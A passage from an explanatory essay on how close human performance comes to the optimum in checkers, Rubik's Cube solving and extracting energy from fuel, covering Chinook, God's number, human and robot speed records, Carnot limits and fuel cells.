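Analysts have found missed draws in some top-level games. Ed Gilbert used the playing program KingsRow and his own ten-piece database to analyse a game that Tinsley won against Walter Hellman, another world champion. He found that Hellman still had a draw at the 18th move but chose a losing move, according to the checkers website The Checker Maven. *Did Willie Ryan Make A Blunder That Cost Him The World Championship?*, from the same website, reports that Ryan lost a drawn position against Hellman in a world championship match. After a match against Derek Oldbury, Tinsley himself showed that Oldbury had missed draws in two games.

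These cases show that top players sometimes lost games they could have drawn, but not how often. Writers choose such games for their memorable mistakes, so the games are not a representative sample. A fair estimate would need every game from a set of championship matches, including the uneventful draws.

Masters also shared some errors. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that they had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook disproved it in less than a second. When Schaeffer and Lake checked Chinook's library of 60,000 opening positions, most of them from published analysis, they made hundreds of corrections. A player who had memorized all the published analysis would still have made some mistakes.

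### What the machine added

The proof confirmed the grandmasters' belief that checkers is a draw, but it did not make the game easier to understand. Epstein (2022) notes in *Playing for More than the Win* that Chinook could not explain why a move outside its stored analysis was wrong, beyond the fact that a better one existed.

Chinook was already very hard to beat before the proof. Schaeffer and Lake counted one loss in its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, or about 0.4%. That rate is similar to the upper estimate for Tinsley's career, but Chinook was playing mostly grandmasters. A program that uses the proof never has to lose a game that starts from the normal position.

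A program does not get tired or ill, but a fault can stop it from playing a drawing move in time, even though the proof guarantees that such a move exists. In game 18 in 1992, Chinook failed to move for 33 minutes. The team first suspected the heat, because hotel staff had left the lights on and the air conditioning off overnight, and the playing room was above 80°F. But the same fault appeared in two later games, and Schaeffer came to think that it might lie in how the computer's eight processors shared its output system.

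Chinook also became better at beating weaker players. Most programs score every draw as zero, but Schaeffer and Lake had Chinook score some draws slightly higher than others, from just below zero to a third of a piece. Chinook could then keep the draw while making it hard for the opponent to find, which turned several drawn tournament games into wins. Schaeffer and Lake call a game ultra-strongly solved when a program can determine the result of every position and improve its chances against a fallible opponent.

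A machine still cannot do better than draw against a perfect player. Measured by the share of games not lost, Tinsley could have improved by less than half a percentage point on his career record and by about five points on his 1992 results against Chinook. But a program that never loses is infinitely more reliable than he was if reliability is measured by the ratio of their losses.

As The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007) notes, anyone with a powerful enough computer, the database and the right software can draw every game. Only people playing without such help still had room to improve.

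### Choosing the opening by lot

According to *How Checkers Was Solved*, most games between top players are draws, and serious matches do not begin from the normal starting position. Players find that position boring, so tournament organisers choose the first three moves at random. Schaeffer and Lake describe a ballot, or lottery, of 144 three-move openings.

Random openings prevent players from repeating the same safe opening in every game. Players have to know many openings, including some that put one side under pressure from the start and leave it few safe moves. In game 32 of the 1992 match, Chinook had the weaker side of an opening, and Schaeffer thought at one point that every move except the one it chose would lose. A well-prepared player is more likely to survive such a position, so random openings can reveal differences between players that the normal start would hide. Tinsley and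 Chinook still drew 33 of their 39 games.

The ballot makes perfect play harder but doesn't raise the score it guarantees. In 1992, the players normally played two games from each opening, swapping sides after the first. If the opening is a draw, two perfect players draw both games. If one side has a forced win, each player wins once, so they score one point each in either case. A better player can gain from the ballot only because the opponent has more opportunities to make mistakes.

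The final game of the 1992 match began with the White Doctor, an opening that players feared because one side has to give up a piece early. Tinsley had the weaker side. Chinook was one point behind and needed a win, so its team had adjusted its settings before the game. The program passed up a move that it had calculated would lead to a draw, played another, and lost. In 2005, Schaeffer's team proved in *Solving Checkers* that the White Doctor is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

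One of the 19 three-move openings in the 2007 proof (12–16, 24–19, 9–13) is a loss for Black, so a lottery over all legal openings would sometimes start a player in a lost position. The proof settled the game that most people play at home, but it did not need to establish the value of every opening in the ballot, so it did not settle every version that Tinsley had to play in championships.

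## The Rubik's Cube, where the answer depends on what is measured

A Rubik's Cube has six faces of nine coloured squares each. Turning the faces mixes the colours, and the puzzle is to bring each face back to a single colour. Ernő Rubik, the Hungarian architect who invented the Cube in 1974, needed a month to solve it the first time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot Sets New Rubik's Cube Speed Record*. Performance in tic-tac-toe and checkers was measured by games not lost, but the Cube has no opponent, so it needs a different measure. Grace's claim that machines cannot solve Cubes "much more reliably" than people is about how often a solver succeeds. Solvers also compete to use the fewest moves and to finish fastest, and the gap between people and machines is quite different on those measures.

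### Solving every scramble

The six centre squares never change places relative to one another, so each centre shows what colour its face should be. The other pieces are eight corners with three colours each and 12 edges with two. A solver has to put each of these 20 pieces in the right place and the right way round.

Most beginners learn to do this one layer at a time:

1. Make a cross on the first face by placing its four edges around the centre, so that their other colours match the neighbouring centres.
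2. Add the four corners, which completes the first layer.
3. Place the four edges of the middle layer.
4. Turn the Cube over and flip the edges of the last layer until they form a cross.
5. Swap those edges until they match the side centres.
6. Move the last four corners to their places.
7. Twist the corners until their colours face the right way.

Beginners can usually work out the first cross by trial and error. After that they rely on short memorized sequences of turns, which cubers call algorithms. Each one changes a few pieces and restores the parts the solver has already finished. Many algorithms make some turns, turn the last layer to bring a different piece into position, and then undo the first turns. This restores most of the Cube, but not all of it, because a different piece is now in position.

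The method covers every case that can arise, so a person who knows it can solve any legal scramble, meaning one made by turning the faces. A Cube taken apart and reassembled at random has only a one in 12 chance of being solvable, because turns alone can never twist a single corner, flip a single edge or swap just two pieces. No machine could solve the unsolvable Cubes by turning them either, so the optimum of 100% applies only to legal scrambles.

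Mistakes also do less harm than in tic-tac-toe, where one wrong move against a perfect player loses the game. A cuber who makes a wrong turn still has a solvable Cube and can go back to an earlier step. The colours show when the puzzle is finished. With no time limit, a careful person who knows a method should fail only if they give up.

Competition results would make people look less reliable than this. The World Cube Association, which has overseen millions of refereed solves, records an attempt as "did not finish" if the competitor stops the clock when the Cube is more than one turn from solved. Someone who does this could usually have finished a few seconds later, but took a risk to get a faster time. Any measured rate of human failure therefore depends on how much time people have and how much they hurry.

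For machines, planning the solution and turning the Cube are separate tasks. A program given the colours can solve any legal scramble. In 1992 Herbert Kociemba, a German mathematics teacher, devised a method that typically finds a solution of 20 moves or fewer in a fraction of a second.

Turning a real Cube at high speed is harder. In May 2024, engineers at Mitsubishi Electric tried to set a speed record with a robot called TOKUFASTbot. Smithsonian magazine reports that the robot jammed the Cube on its first attempt by turning the faces too fast, then succeeded on its second after the engineers spent about 20 minutes adjusting it. The robot also sometimes had trouble telling red from orange, and shadows could affect how it read the colours. Its successor set a record on the first try in 2026.

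A couple of record attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the engineers were running their machines as fast as they dared, much as speedcubers do. A slower robot would presumably jam less often, but it could solve few more scrambles than a patient person who already solves nearly all of them. Grace's claim therefore holds if reliability means the percentage of scrambles solved.

### Counting moves and positions

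The Cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, or about 43 quintillion. The eight corners can be in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and seven of them can each be twisted in three ways, which fixes the twist of the eighth. The 12 edges can be in 12! orders, and 11 of them can each be flipped or not, which fixes the last. Only half of the combined orders are possible, because turns cannot swap just two pieces:

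8! × 3⁷ × 12! × 2¹¹ / 2 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹.

A face turn is a turn of one face by any amount, so a quarter turn and a half turn each count as one move. There are 18 possible face turns, because each of the six faces can make a quarter turn clockwise, a quarter turn anticlockwise or a half turn. In the quarter-turn count, the other common measure, a half turn counts as two moves.

Cubers call the number of moves that the hardest position needs "God's number", because an all-knowing solver would always use the shortest solution. By 1980, mathematicians knew that it was at least 18 in face turns. There are only about 20 quintillion effectively different sequences of 17 or fewer moves, too few to reach all 43 quintillion positions, so some positions must need at least 18. This argument doesn't identify any of those positions.

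In 1995, Michael Reid proved that a position called the superflip cannot be solved in fewer than 20 moves. In the superflip, every piece is in its place and every corner is the right way round, but all 12 edges are flipped. Dik Winter had found a 20-move solution in 1992.

Mathematicians took longer to prove that 20 moves are always enough. Adding up the most moves that each stage of a solving method can need gives an upper limit, which they lowered by finding better stages. Kociemba's method has two stages. The first brings the Cube to a position that can be solved using only half turns of the four side faces and any turns of the top and bottom, and the second solves it with those turns. The first takes at most 12 moves and the second at most 18, for a limit of 30, which Reid lowered to 29.

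| Year | Face turns proved to be enough | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 52 | Morwen Thistlethwaite |
| 1992 | 37 | Dik Winter |
| 1995 | 29 | Michael Reid |
| 2007 | 26 | Dan Kunkle and Gene Cooperman |
| 2008 | 22 | Tomas Rokicki and John Welborn |
| 2010 | 20 | Rokicki, Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge |

### Proving that 20 moves are always enough

In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and Dethridge (2010) explain how they finished the proof. They used computers to find a solution of 20 moves or fewer for every position, either directly or by solving an equivalent position.

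They began by dividing the positions into 2,217,093,120 sets of 19,508,428,800 each. Two positions are in the same set if their corners are twisted the same way, their edges are flipped the same way, and the same four places hold the edges that belong in the middle layer. These are the features the first stage of Kociemba's method has to correct, so any sequence of turns that completes that stage for one position in a set also completes it for all the others.

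This made it possible to solve a whole set at once. Each sequence that completes the first stage and then finishes the Cube solves exactly one position in the set. A program can therefore generate sequences and tick off the positions they solve, instead of searching separately for each position. Each set was small enough to fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

Symmetry reduced the number of sets to solve. Turning a scrambled Cube upside down or replacing it with its mirror image does not change how many moves it needs. There are 24 ways to hold a Cube, and mirror images double this to 48, so most positions belong to a group of 48 equivalent ones. The team chose sets so that every position, or an equivalent one, was in at least one of them. This left 55,882,296 sets, about one in 40 of the original number.

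They also avoided unnecessary work by not looking for the shortest solutions. The superflip had already shown that God's number is at least 20, so any solution of 20 moves or fewer was good enough. The rates that Rokicki and colleagues give for a good desktop computer show how much each choice saved:

| Method | Positions solved per second | Time for the whole Cube on one computer |
|---|---|---|
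| Shortest solution, one position at a time | 0.36 | 4 trillion years |
| 20 moves or fewer, one position at a time | 3,900 | 350 million years |
| Shortest solution, a whole set at a time | 2 million | 690,000 years |
| 20 moves or fewer, a whole set at a time | 1 billion | 1,400 years |
| The same, using symmetry | 1 billion | 35 years |

Google donated the 35 years of computer time and finished the work in a few weeks by spreading it over many machines. Nobody could check the result by hand, but the team released its source code so others could rerun parts of the proof.

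God's number depends on how moves are counted. It is 26 if each quarter turn counts as one move. In 1998, Reid found a position that needs 26 quarter turns, and in August 2014, Rokicki and Davidson proved that no position needs more (*God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*). The superflip takes only 24 quarter turns, so it is not the hardest position by this count. If turning a middle layer also counts as a single move, God's number is still unknown but lies between 18 and 20.

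### How many moves a typical scramble needs

Very few positions need 20 face turns. Rokicki and colleagues counted the positions that need up to 15 moves exactly and estimated the rest. Someone who scrambles a Cube at random can expect roughly these chances:

| Fewest face turns needed | Share of scrambles |
|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 0.2% |
| 16 | 2.6% |
| 17 | 26.7% |
| 18 | 67.0% |
| 19 | 3.4% |
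| 20 | About 1 in 90 billion |

A random scramble needs about 17.7 moves on average. This is a better standard for judging people than God's number, because someone who takes 20 moves on a typical scramble has used about two more than necessary.

A Cube solution is also easier to check than a game of checkers. Evaluating a checkers position outside the published proof can take a long new search, whereas the 2010 desktop computer found the shortest solution to a random scramble in about three seconds. Researchers can therefore compare any human solution with the shortest one for the same scramble.

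### People in the fewest-moves event

People who solve the Cube by a memorized method usually take more than 40 moves, according to Rokicki and colleagues. That is more than twice the average optimum. People can do much better when they have time to think. In the World Cube Association's fewest-moves event, competitors have an hour to find and write down the shortest solution they can. They may try out ideas on real Cubes but not use a computer.

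Krakauer, Kardeş and Grochow (2025), in *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube*, found that the best results in this event first reached 20 moves around 2015, about five years after the proof. They describe this as people matching God's number, which is the optimum only for the hardest positions, and competitors almost never face one of those. Someone who averaged 20 moves over many scrambles could still save about 2.3 moves per solve on average, or 11%. Compared with a 40-move method, that person would have achieved about 90% of the possible reduction in moves.

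Individual solutions can be closer to the optimum than that. In 2019, the Italian competitor Sebastiano Tronto solved an official scramble in 16 moves. Fewer than 3% of random scrambles can be solved in 16 moves or fewer, so he needed a favourable scramble as well as skill. Of the scrambles that can be, more than nine in ten need all 16 moves, so his solution was probably optimal. This estimate is rough because people may find a 16-move solution more easily when a shorter one also exists.

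Records make people look closer to the optimum than they usually are, because competitors usually set them on scrambles that happen to have short solutions. The average distance from the optimum over every scramble in a competition would be a fairer measure, and it would take only seconds per scramble to calculate. Judging by the records, the best competitors come within a few moves of the optimum when they have an hour. Anyone with a solving program can reach it.

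### How fast people solve the Cube

Even where people perform close to the limit, a machine may be able to do the task much faster or more cheaply (AI Impacts, 2022), and the Cube is a clear example.

Xuanyi Geng, a nine-year-old from China, holds the human record for a single solve. He took 2.51 seconds at a competition in Guangzhou on 6 October 2026, according to MixNews' *Девятилетний китаец установил новый рекорд скорости сборки кубика Рубика* (2026). The previous record, 2.76 seconds, had stood for eight months.

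A single solve depends partly on luck, so competitors also receive an average over five solves. In April 2026, Geng took 3.79, 4.33, 3.61, 3.74 and 2.80 seconds in one round. The rules drop the fastest and slowest times, so his average was 3.71 seconds, a record, as NDTV's *Chinese Boy Solves 3x3x3 Cube In Seconds, Sets New World Record* (2026) reports. Even in that round, his slowest solve took about 50% longer than his fastest.

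A speedcuber's speed depends on how fast they can turn the faces, how quickly they recognize what to do next, and how many turns their method needs. The most common method in competition, CFOP, is a faster version of the beginner's approach. Krakauer and colleagues note that full CFOP uses about a hundred memorized algorithms. Some speedcubers learn hundreds more to finish the last layer in fewer steps.

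A solver who finishes a Cube in 3.71 seconds with 40 turns makes about 11 turns a second. At that pace, an 18-move solution would take only 1.7 seconds. But the solver would have to find it during the 15-second inspection period before the clock starts, while fewest-moves competitors have an hour to look for theirs. Very short solutions can also be awkward to turn quickly. So people could probably go faster with better planning alone, but it is hard to tell how much faster.

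### How fast robots solve the Cube

In 2009, the fastest robot needed more than a minute, which was much slower than the best people.

| Date | Builder | Robot record in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Not given | 64 |
| 2018 | Students at MIT | 0.380 |
| May 2024 | Mitsubishi Electric | 0.305 |
| April 2025 | Students at Purdue University | 0.103 |
| November 2026 | Mitsubishi Electric | 0.081 |

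The Purdue students' machine was nearly three times as fast as the one it replaced, according to Purdue University's *Purdue ECE students shatter Guinness World Record for fastest puzzle cube-solving robot* (2025). Matthew Patrohay, one of the students, thought they might get below 100 milliseconds, but he said in a video quoted by Smithsonian magazine that 103 milliseconds was "going to be very tough to beat". Mitsubishi Electric beat it 19 months later with a new version of TOKUFASTbot, and Guinness World Records certified the time on 26 November 2026, according to Libero's *Più veloce di un battito di ciglia* (2026).

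The new robot turns a face by 90 degrees in 0.004 seconds. Twenty such turns, one after another, would take 0.080 seconds, almost the entire record time. The robot also has to see the Cube and work out a solution before the clock stops, so it can save little time except by turning faster or overlapping turns. Xataka's *Un robot de Mitsubishi resuelve el cubo de Rubik en 0,081 segundos* explains that the Purdue students saved time by starting to turn one face before another had finished.

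The solution with the fewest moves is not always the fastest for a robot. A half turn counts as one move but takes longer than a quarter turn, and two opposite faces can turn at the same time but count as two moves. A robot may therefore finish sooner with a solution that takes a few more moves but suits its motors.

The Cube itself is another obstacle. At these speeds, Patrohay said, "the pieces just snap in half and fall apart". Turning a face in half the time takes four times the acceleration, and so four times the force. Mitsubishi Electric's 2024 robot took 0.009 seconds for a quarter turn, so cutting this to 0.004 seconds required about five times the acceleration. The students strengthened the inside of their Cube with 3D-printed nylon, and Patrohay suggested that a carbon-fibre Cube could go even faster.

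### Why nobody knows the optimum for time

The minimum number of moves needed to solve a Cube depends only on the arrangement of its pieces, and a computer can search the finite number of arrangements. The minimum time also depends on the robot's motors and camera, the strength of the Cube, and how much the rules allow builders to change it. Nobody has proved how fast the best possible combination of these would be.

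The speed of light limits how fast a Cube can be solved, but that limit is too far away to be useful because any real Cube would fly apart long before its pieces got near that speed. A corner of a standard Cube travels about six centimetres in a quarter turn, so at the speed of light 20 turns could take about four billionths of a second, roughly 20 million times less than the current record.

The comparison between people and robots is therefore between records, and the real room above human level could be larger than the gap between those records. Geng's 2.51 seconds is 31 times as long as the robot's 0.081 seconds, and his record average is 46 times as long.

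Even these ratios understate the robot's advantage because, as ZME Science notes, people study the Cube before their time begins, while a robot's time begins as soon as the Cube comes into view. A person who used all 15 seconds of inspection and then solved the Cube in 2.51 seconds would take 17.51 seconds in total, or 216 times the robot's record.

### How human performance has improved

Krakauer and colleagues studied how the human records have fallen. They used World Cube Association records for Cubes with three to seven squares along each side, which go back as far as 2003 for the standard size. They also used records for blindfolded solving of Cubes with three to five squares along each side. For each year, they averaged the times that broke a record.

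The paper found that an exponential curve fitted the times better than a straight line or a power law. Times for all five sizes halved about every ten years. Dividing each size's times by its first competitive time made the five curves fall on top of one another. Blindfolded solving followed a different pattern, which the paper attributes to the extra difficulty of memorizing the Cube before starting.

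To explain the curves, they treat a solver as someone taking steps towards or away from the solved position. Suppose each turn has a probability *p* of bringing the Cube one move closer and otherwise takes it one move further away. The average progress per turn is then 2*p* − 1, so starting from a position 20 moves away, the expected number of turns is

20 / (2*p* − 1).

A perfect solver has *p* = 1 and takes 20 turns. Someone with *p* = 0.75 takes 40 turns on average, because one turn in four goes the wrong way and another has to undo it.

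Krakauer and colleagues assume that *p* rises from one half towards one along an S-shaped learning curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Substituting their curve into the formula gives an expected solution of

20 × (1 + *e*^(*r*(*τ* − *T*))) turns,

where *T* is the year, *r* is how fast people learn and *τ* is the year when they learn fastest. The part above 20 shrinks by the same proportion every year, so the model predicts the kind of exponential improvement that they observed.

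Real solvers do not wander as they do in this simple model. A solver may knowingly use a memorized algorithm that takes the Cube further from solved for several turns before bringing it closer. The model also starts every solve 20 moves from solved, although a typical scramble is only about 18 moves away. It describes the overall pace of improvement better than it describes what a person does during a solve.

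They also found that solution lengths improved twice as fast as solving times, and suggest that hand speed limited the improvement in times. However, the solution lengths come from the fewest-moves event, in which competitors have an hour to think. A speedcuber cannot use most of those improvements in a three-second solve, so hand speed may not be the main reason for the difference.

The times in their data appeared to be levelling off at between three and four seconds. Both single-solve records set so far in 2026 are below three. In June 2023, Max Park of the United States held the record with 3.13 seconds. Geng's time is about 20% lower, which is close to the pace of halving every ten years. Two records don't establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that people had nearly reached their limit.

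At that pace, people would still need about 50 years to match the robot's current time, and they would almost certainly reach the limit of human hand speed first. That limit doesn't affect planning, which is why people can come so close to the optimum in moves but remain so far behind robots in time.

Grace chose the only measure on which a person who knows a method for solving the Cube can hardly improve. If she had written "much faster", the Cube would have been an example of a task where people can still improve a lot. Her fuel example also depends on the measure.

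| Measure | Optimum | People | Machines | Room above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of legal scrambles solved, with no time limit | 100% | Nearly 100% for a careful person who knows a method | 100% for a planning program, though fast robots can jam or break the Cube | Almost none in percentage points |
| Face turns used | About 17.7 on average and 20 at most | About 20 for top results with an hour to think, and over 40 with a memorized method | The optimum, after about three seconds of computing | About 2 moves with an hour to think, and over 20 with a memorized method |
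| Seconds taken | Unknown | 2.51 for one solve and 3.71 for an average | 0.081 | At least a factor of 31 |

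## Getting energy out of fuel

"Extracting calories from fuel" is the last of Grace's three examples of tasks that people already do about as well as anyone could. As with the Cube, how close people are to the optimum depends on the measure. The phrase could mean releasing a fuel's heat, turning that heat into useful work such as generating electricity, or extracting all the energy in the fuel's matter. People can release nearly all the heat available from burning, and the best power plants turn a little under two-thirds of it into electricity. Burning releases almost none of the energy in the fuel's matter.

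The optimum here follows from physical law rather than the rules of a game. The comparison is with aided humans, so "human level" means the performance of the best machines engineers have built.

### Releasing heat

A fuel's heating value is the heat that a fixed amount of it, such as a kilogram, gives off when it burns completely. Most fuels contain hydrogen, which burns to form water, and the water usually leaves as vapour. The vapour carries off heat that it would give back if it condensed. The higher heating value includes this heat and the lower heating value leaves it out, as NPTEL's *Introduction to Combustion*, a set of lecture notes, explains. Wikimedia Foundation's *Higher heating value* (2010) lists both for common fuels:

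| Fuel | Higher value (MJ/kg) | Lower value (MJ/kg) | Share of heat in the vapour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (anthracite) | 34.1 | 33.3 | 2% |
| Petrol | 46.7 | 42.5 | 9% |
| Methane | 55.5 | 50.1 | 10% |
| Hydrogen | 141.9 | 120.1 | 15% |

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Glossary* gives the higher heating value as the agency's usual choice, but many engineers and European power plants use the lower one, according to LibreTexts' *Heating Values of Various Fuels*. A boiler that captures 90% of methane's higher heating value captures 99.7% of the lower one, so the lower value can make it look almost perfect when it is not. A boiler that condenses the water vapour in its exhaust can even exceed 100% efficiency on the lower value. The higher value is therefore the better standard for judging how much a boiler could still improve.

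Large boilers come close to the optimum. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts the combustion efficiency of most modern coal-fired units at 90% to 94%. Little of the loss is unburnt coal. At the start of one of the paper's tests, the ash in the exhaust was 0.56% carbon. If ash made up a fifth of the coal, the unburnt carbon would come to about 0.1% of the coal's weight. Most of the loss is heat that leaves with the exhaust gas, which was at about 137 °C at the start of another test.

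Cooling the exhaust further would recover more of this heat. But water would then condense and dissolve acidic gases from the smoke, and LibreTexts notes that the acid would corrode the equipment. Natural gas contains very little sulphur, so household gas boilers can condense the water without much trouble, and good ones capture more than 90% of the higher heating value.

Grace's claim is strongest on this reading. A perfect boiler would need only 6% to 10% less fuel than a modern coal unit to supply the same heat. Typical plants have more room to improve than the best ones. *Optimize Power Plant Operations* estimates that existing technologies and practices for the boiler and its associated equipment could cut a plant's greenhouse gas emissions by 4% to 7% on average, with the largest potential cuts at plants built between the 1950s and the 1970s.

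People are also close to the optimum at getting energy from food. Around 1900, the American chemist Wilbur Atwater worked out that people on a mixed diet absorb about 97% of the energy in carbohydrate, 95% of the energy in fat and 92% of the energy in protein. The body then loses some of the protein's energy in urine. People absorb less from fibrous foods and whole nuts, though grinding and cooking help.

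### The limit on turning heat into work

A power plant has a harder task than a boiler because no engine can turn all the heat it receives into work. The French engineer Sadi Carnot discovered the reason in 1824, and physicists later stated it in terms of entropy, a quantity whose total never falls.

Suppose an engine takes in heat *Q*₁ from a source at temperature *T*₁, turns some of it into work, and passes the remaining heat, *Q*₂, to its surroundings at temperature *T*₂. Energy is conserved, so the work is *Q*₁ − *Q*₂. Taking heat from the source lowers the source's entropy by *Q*₁/*T*₁, and adding heat to the surroundings raises theirs by *Q*₂/*T*₂. The total cannot fall, so *Q*₂/*T*₂ must be at least as large as *Q*₁/*T*₁. The engine must therefore give up at least *Q*₁ × *T*₂/*T*₁ as waste heat, and the share of the heat that it turns into work can be at most

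1 − *T*₂/*T*₁.

This is the Carnot limit. The temperatures must be in kelvin, which count from absolute zero and are 273 higher than the same temperatures in degrees Celsius. The gas in the most advanced gas turbines reaches about 1,600 °C, or 1,873 kelvin. If the surroundings are at 20 °C, or 293 kelvin, the limit is

1 − 293/1,873 = 84%.

A cleverer designer could raise the limit by making the turbine run hotter, but could not build an engine that exceeds it.

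### How close the best power plants come

The most efficient large plants burn natural gas and use the heat twice, in a combined cycle. A compressor squeezes air into a chamber where the gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins a turbine. The exhaust is then still hot enough to boil water, and the steam drives another turbine. Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential*, studied a 1,180-megawatt combined-cycle plant. Its gas turbines alone averaged about 39% efficiency. Their exhaust reached the steam boiler at about 660 °C, and with the steam turbine the whole plant averaged 56.6%.

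The record is higher, and has risen slowly:

| Year | Plant | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bouchain, France | 62.22% |
| 2018 | Nishi-Nagoya, Japan | 63.08% |
| 2024 | Keadby-2, United Kingdom | 64.2% |

The first two figures come from Power Magazine's *GE HA Turbine Snags Another World Record for CCGT Efficiency*, and the last from Kelsall's *Siemens' large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*. When Bouchain opened, GE, which made its turbine, said that raising power plant efficiency by 1% normally takes 10 years of development. The record then rose by about two percentage points in eight years, which is faster than GE's estimate but still slow.

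Turbine makers normally calculate efficiency from the fuel's lower heating value. If the Keadby-2 figure is also based on it, the plant turns about 58% of the higher heating value into electricity.

At first sight, a plant with an efficiency of 64% and a limit of 84% has 20 points left to gain. But a turbine receives only a little of its heat at the top temperature. The compressor warms the air before any fuel burns, to about 460 °C at the plant that Ashraf and colleagues studied, and the flame then heats it the rest of the way. Heat supplied at 500 °C can do less work than heat supplied at 1,600 °C. If each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, the limit for heating air from *T*ₐ to *T*ᵦ is

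1 − *T*₂ × ln(*T*ᵦ/*T*ₐ) / (*T*ᵦ − *T*ₐ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Heating the air from 460 °C to 1,600 °C gives a limit of about 76%.

So out of every 100 units of heat, a plant with these temperatures must give up at least 24 to its surroundings. If the record plant's temperatures are similar, it loses another 12 through imperfections that better engineering could reduce. Friction in the compressor and turbines wastes some. The gas around the turbine blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so the plant has to blow cooler air through them, which dilutes the hot gas. The plant loses more as heat passes from the exhaust to the cooler water and steam, since every drop in temperature reduces the work the heat can do. Some heat escapes up the chimney.

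Piston engines are less efficient. Their pistons stop moving outward while the gas is still hot, so much of the energy leaves in the exhaust, and some passes into the cooled cylinder walls. In 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Weichai announced a diesel truck engine with an efficiency of 53.09%, and BYD announced a petrol engine for hybrid cars with an efficiency of 46.06%. These are the companies' own figures for each engine's best operating conditions, and an engine in traffic spends much of its time outside those conditions.

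### Fuel cells

The Carnot limit applies only to engines that run on heat, and a fuel cell can get electricity from a fuel without burning it. The cell keeps the fuel and the oxygen apart, so electrons have to travel from one to the other through a wire, which produces a current. A fuel cell is limited too, by the free energy of the reaction, which is the most work the reaction can do at a constant temperature and pressure.

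Two grams of hydrogen release 286 kilojoules of heat when they burn and the water condenses. At 25 °C, up to 237 of those kilojoules can become electricity. The other 49 must leave as heat, because liquid water has less entropy than the gases that formed it, and the heat makes up the difference. The limit is therefore

237/286 = 83%

of the higher heating value, or 98% of the lower one.

An ideal hydrogen fuel cell would produce 1.23 volts, but a real one under load produces about 0.7, because it loses voltage to driving the reaction at a useful speed and to its own electrical resistance. At 0.7 volts, the cell turns about 47% of hydrogen's higher heating value into electricity, or 56% of its lower heating value.

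Raising a fuel cell's temperature speeds up the reaction but lowers the maximum share of the fuel's energy that it can turn into electricity. At 800 °C, the cell can convert at most about 78% of hydrogen's lower heating value. Its waste heat is hot enough to drive an engine, so adding a turbine could recover some of the lost electricity.

Reverion, which builds power plants around high-temperature fuel cells, claimed an electrical efficiency of 74.2% in September 2025 (*Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency*, 2025). This would be 10 percentage points above the best combined-cycle plant, if both figures use the same heating value. The figure is the company's own, and its plants are far smaller than Keadby-2, but it suggests that the combined-cycle record is well below the best that people could do with the same fuel.

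The free energy of methane is about 92% of its higher heating value, and the record combined-cycle plant appears to convert about 58% of that heating value to electricity. A perfect plant could therefore produce about 1.6 times as much electricity from the same gas. This potential gain is far larger than the gain in heat from a perfect boiler, but modest compared with the gap between human and robot times for solving a Cube.

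People are near the optimum at releasing heat from fuel, but not at using fuel to heat houses. A boiler can deliver at most 100% of its fuel's heat. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat into the house from the air outside, so it can deliver more heat than the electricity it uses. Suppose a power plant turns 58% of its fuel's energy into electricity, and a heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Together they deliver 174% of the fuel's heating value, ignoring losses in the power lines. By the reasoning behind the Carnot limit, an ideal heat pump could deliver almost 15 units of heat per unit of electricity when it is 0 °C outside and 20 °C indoors.

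### Chemical energy and nuclear energy

All these limits assume a chemical reaction, which rearranges electrons and leaves the nuclei of atoms unchanged. Almost all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus. By Einstein's equation, *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of any matter is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases 46.7 million joules, so the share is

4.67 × 10⁷ / (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

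or about 5 parts in 10 billion. The exhaust from a kilogram of petrol weighs about half a millionth of a gram less than the petrol and oxygen that went into it.

Physicist Max Tegmark makes this comparison in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which includes a table of how much of a fuel's mass different processes turn into energy. His figures are easy to check:

| Process | Tegmark's figure | Calculated here from | Result |
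|---|---|---|---|
| Burning coal | 0.00000003% | 34.1 MJ/kg, for anthracite | 0.00000004% |
| Burning petrol | 0.00000005% | 46.7 MJ/kg | 0.00000005% |
| Splitting uranium-235 | 0.08% | 200 of 219,000 MeV per atom | 0.09% |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | The masses of four hydrogen atoms and one helium atom | 0.7% |

MeV stands for million electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists use for single atoms. Tegmark's figures are broadly correct. His value for coal is about right for ordinary coal but a little low for anthracite, which contains more energy. Per kilogram, splitting uranium-235 releases nearly two million times as much energy as burning petrol, and fusing hydrogen releases about 14 million times as much.

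Even fusion leaves more than 99% of the fuel's mass-energy unreleased, because it rearranges protons and neutrons without destroying them. Matter and antimatter can turn entirely into energy when they meet, but there is no natural supply of antimatter to use as fuel, and making it takes at least as much energy as it gives back. Tegmark also lists hypothetical methods that use black holes, with efficiencies of up to 90%, but nobody knows how to carry them out. The mass-energy of a fuel is therefore an upper limit that may be far above anything achievable.

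Grace's claim is true only for a given kind of reaction, just as her claim about tic-tac-toe is true only within the rules. An engineer in 1930 could have shown that the best boilers already captured most of the heat in coal, and that no amount of intelligence would get much more heat from burning it. But nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, releases more than a million times as much energy per kilogram of fuel, so the engineer's finding would have been right about boilers without showing that people had nearly reached the limit of getting energy from matter.

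Fission has a lot of room for improvement, because present reactors release about 0.6% of the fission energy in mined uranium and turn only about a third of that into electricity. Only 0.7% of mined uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily in ordinary reactors. Making one tonne of reactor fuel takes about nine tonnes of mined uranium, and the fuel supplies about 50 gigawatt-days of heat (a gigawatt-day is one gigawatt of power for a day). Splitting every atom in the nine tonnes would supply about 8,500 gigawatt-days.

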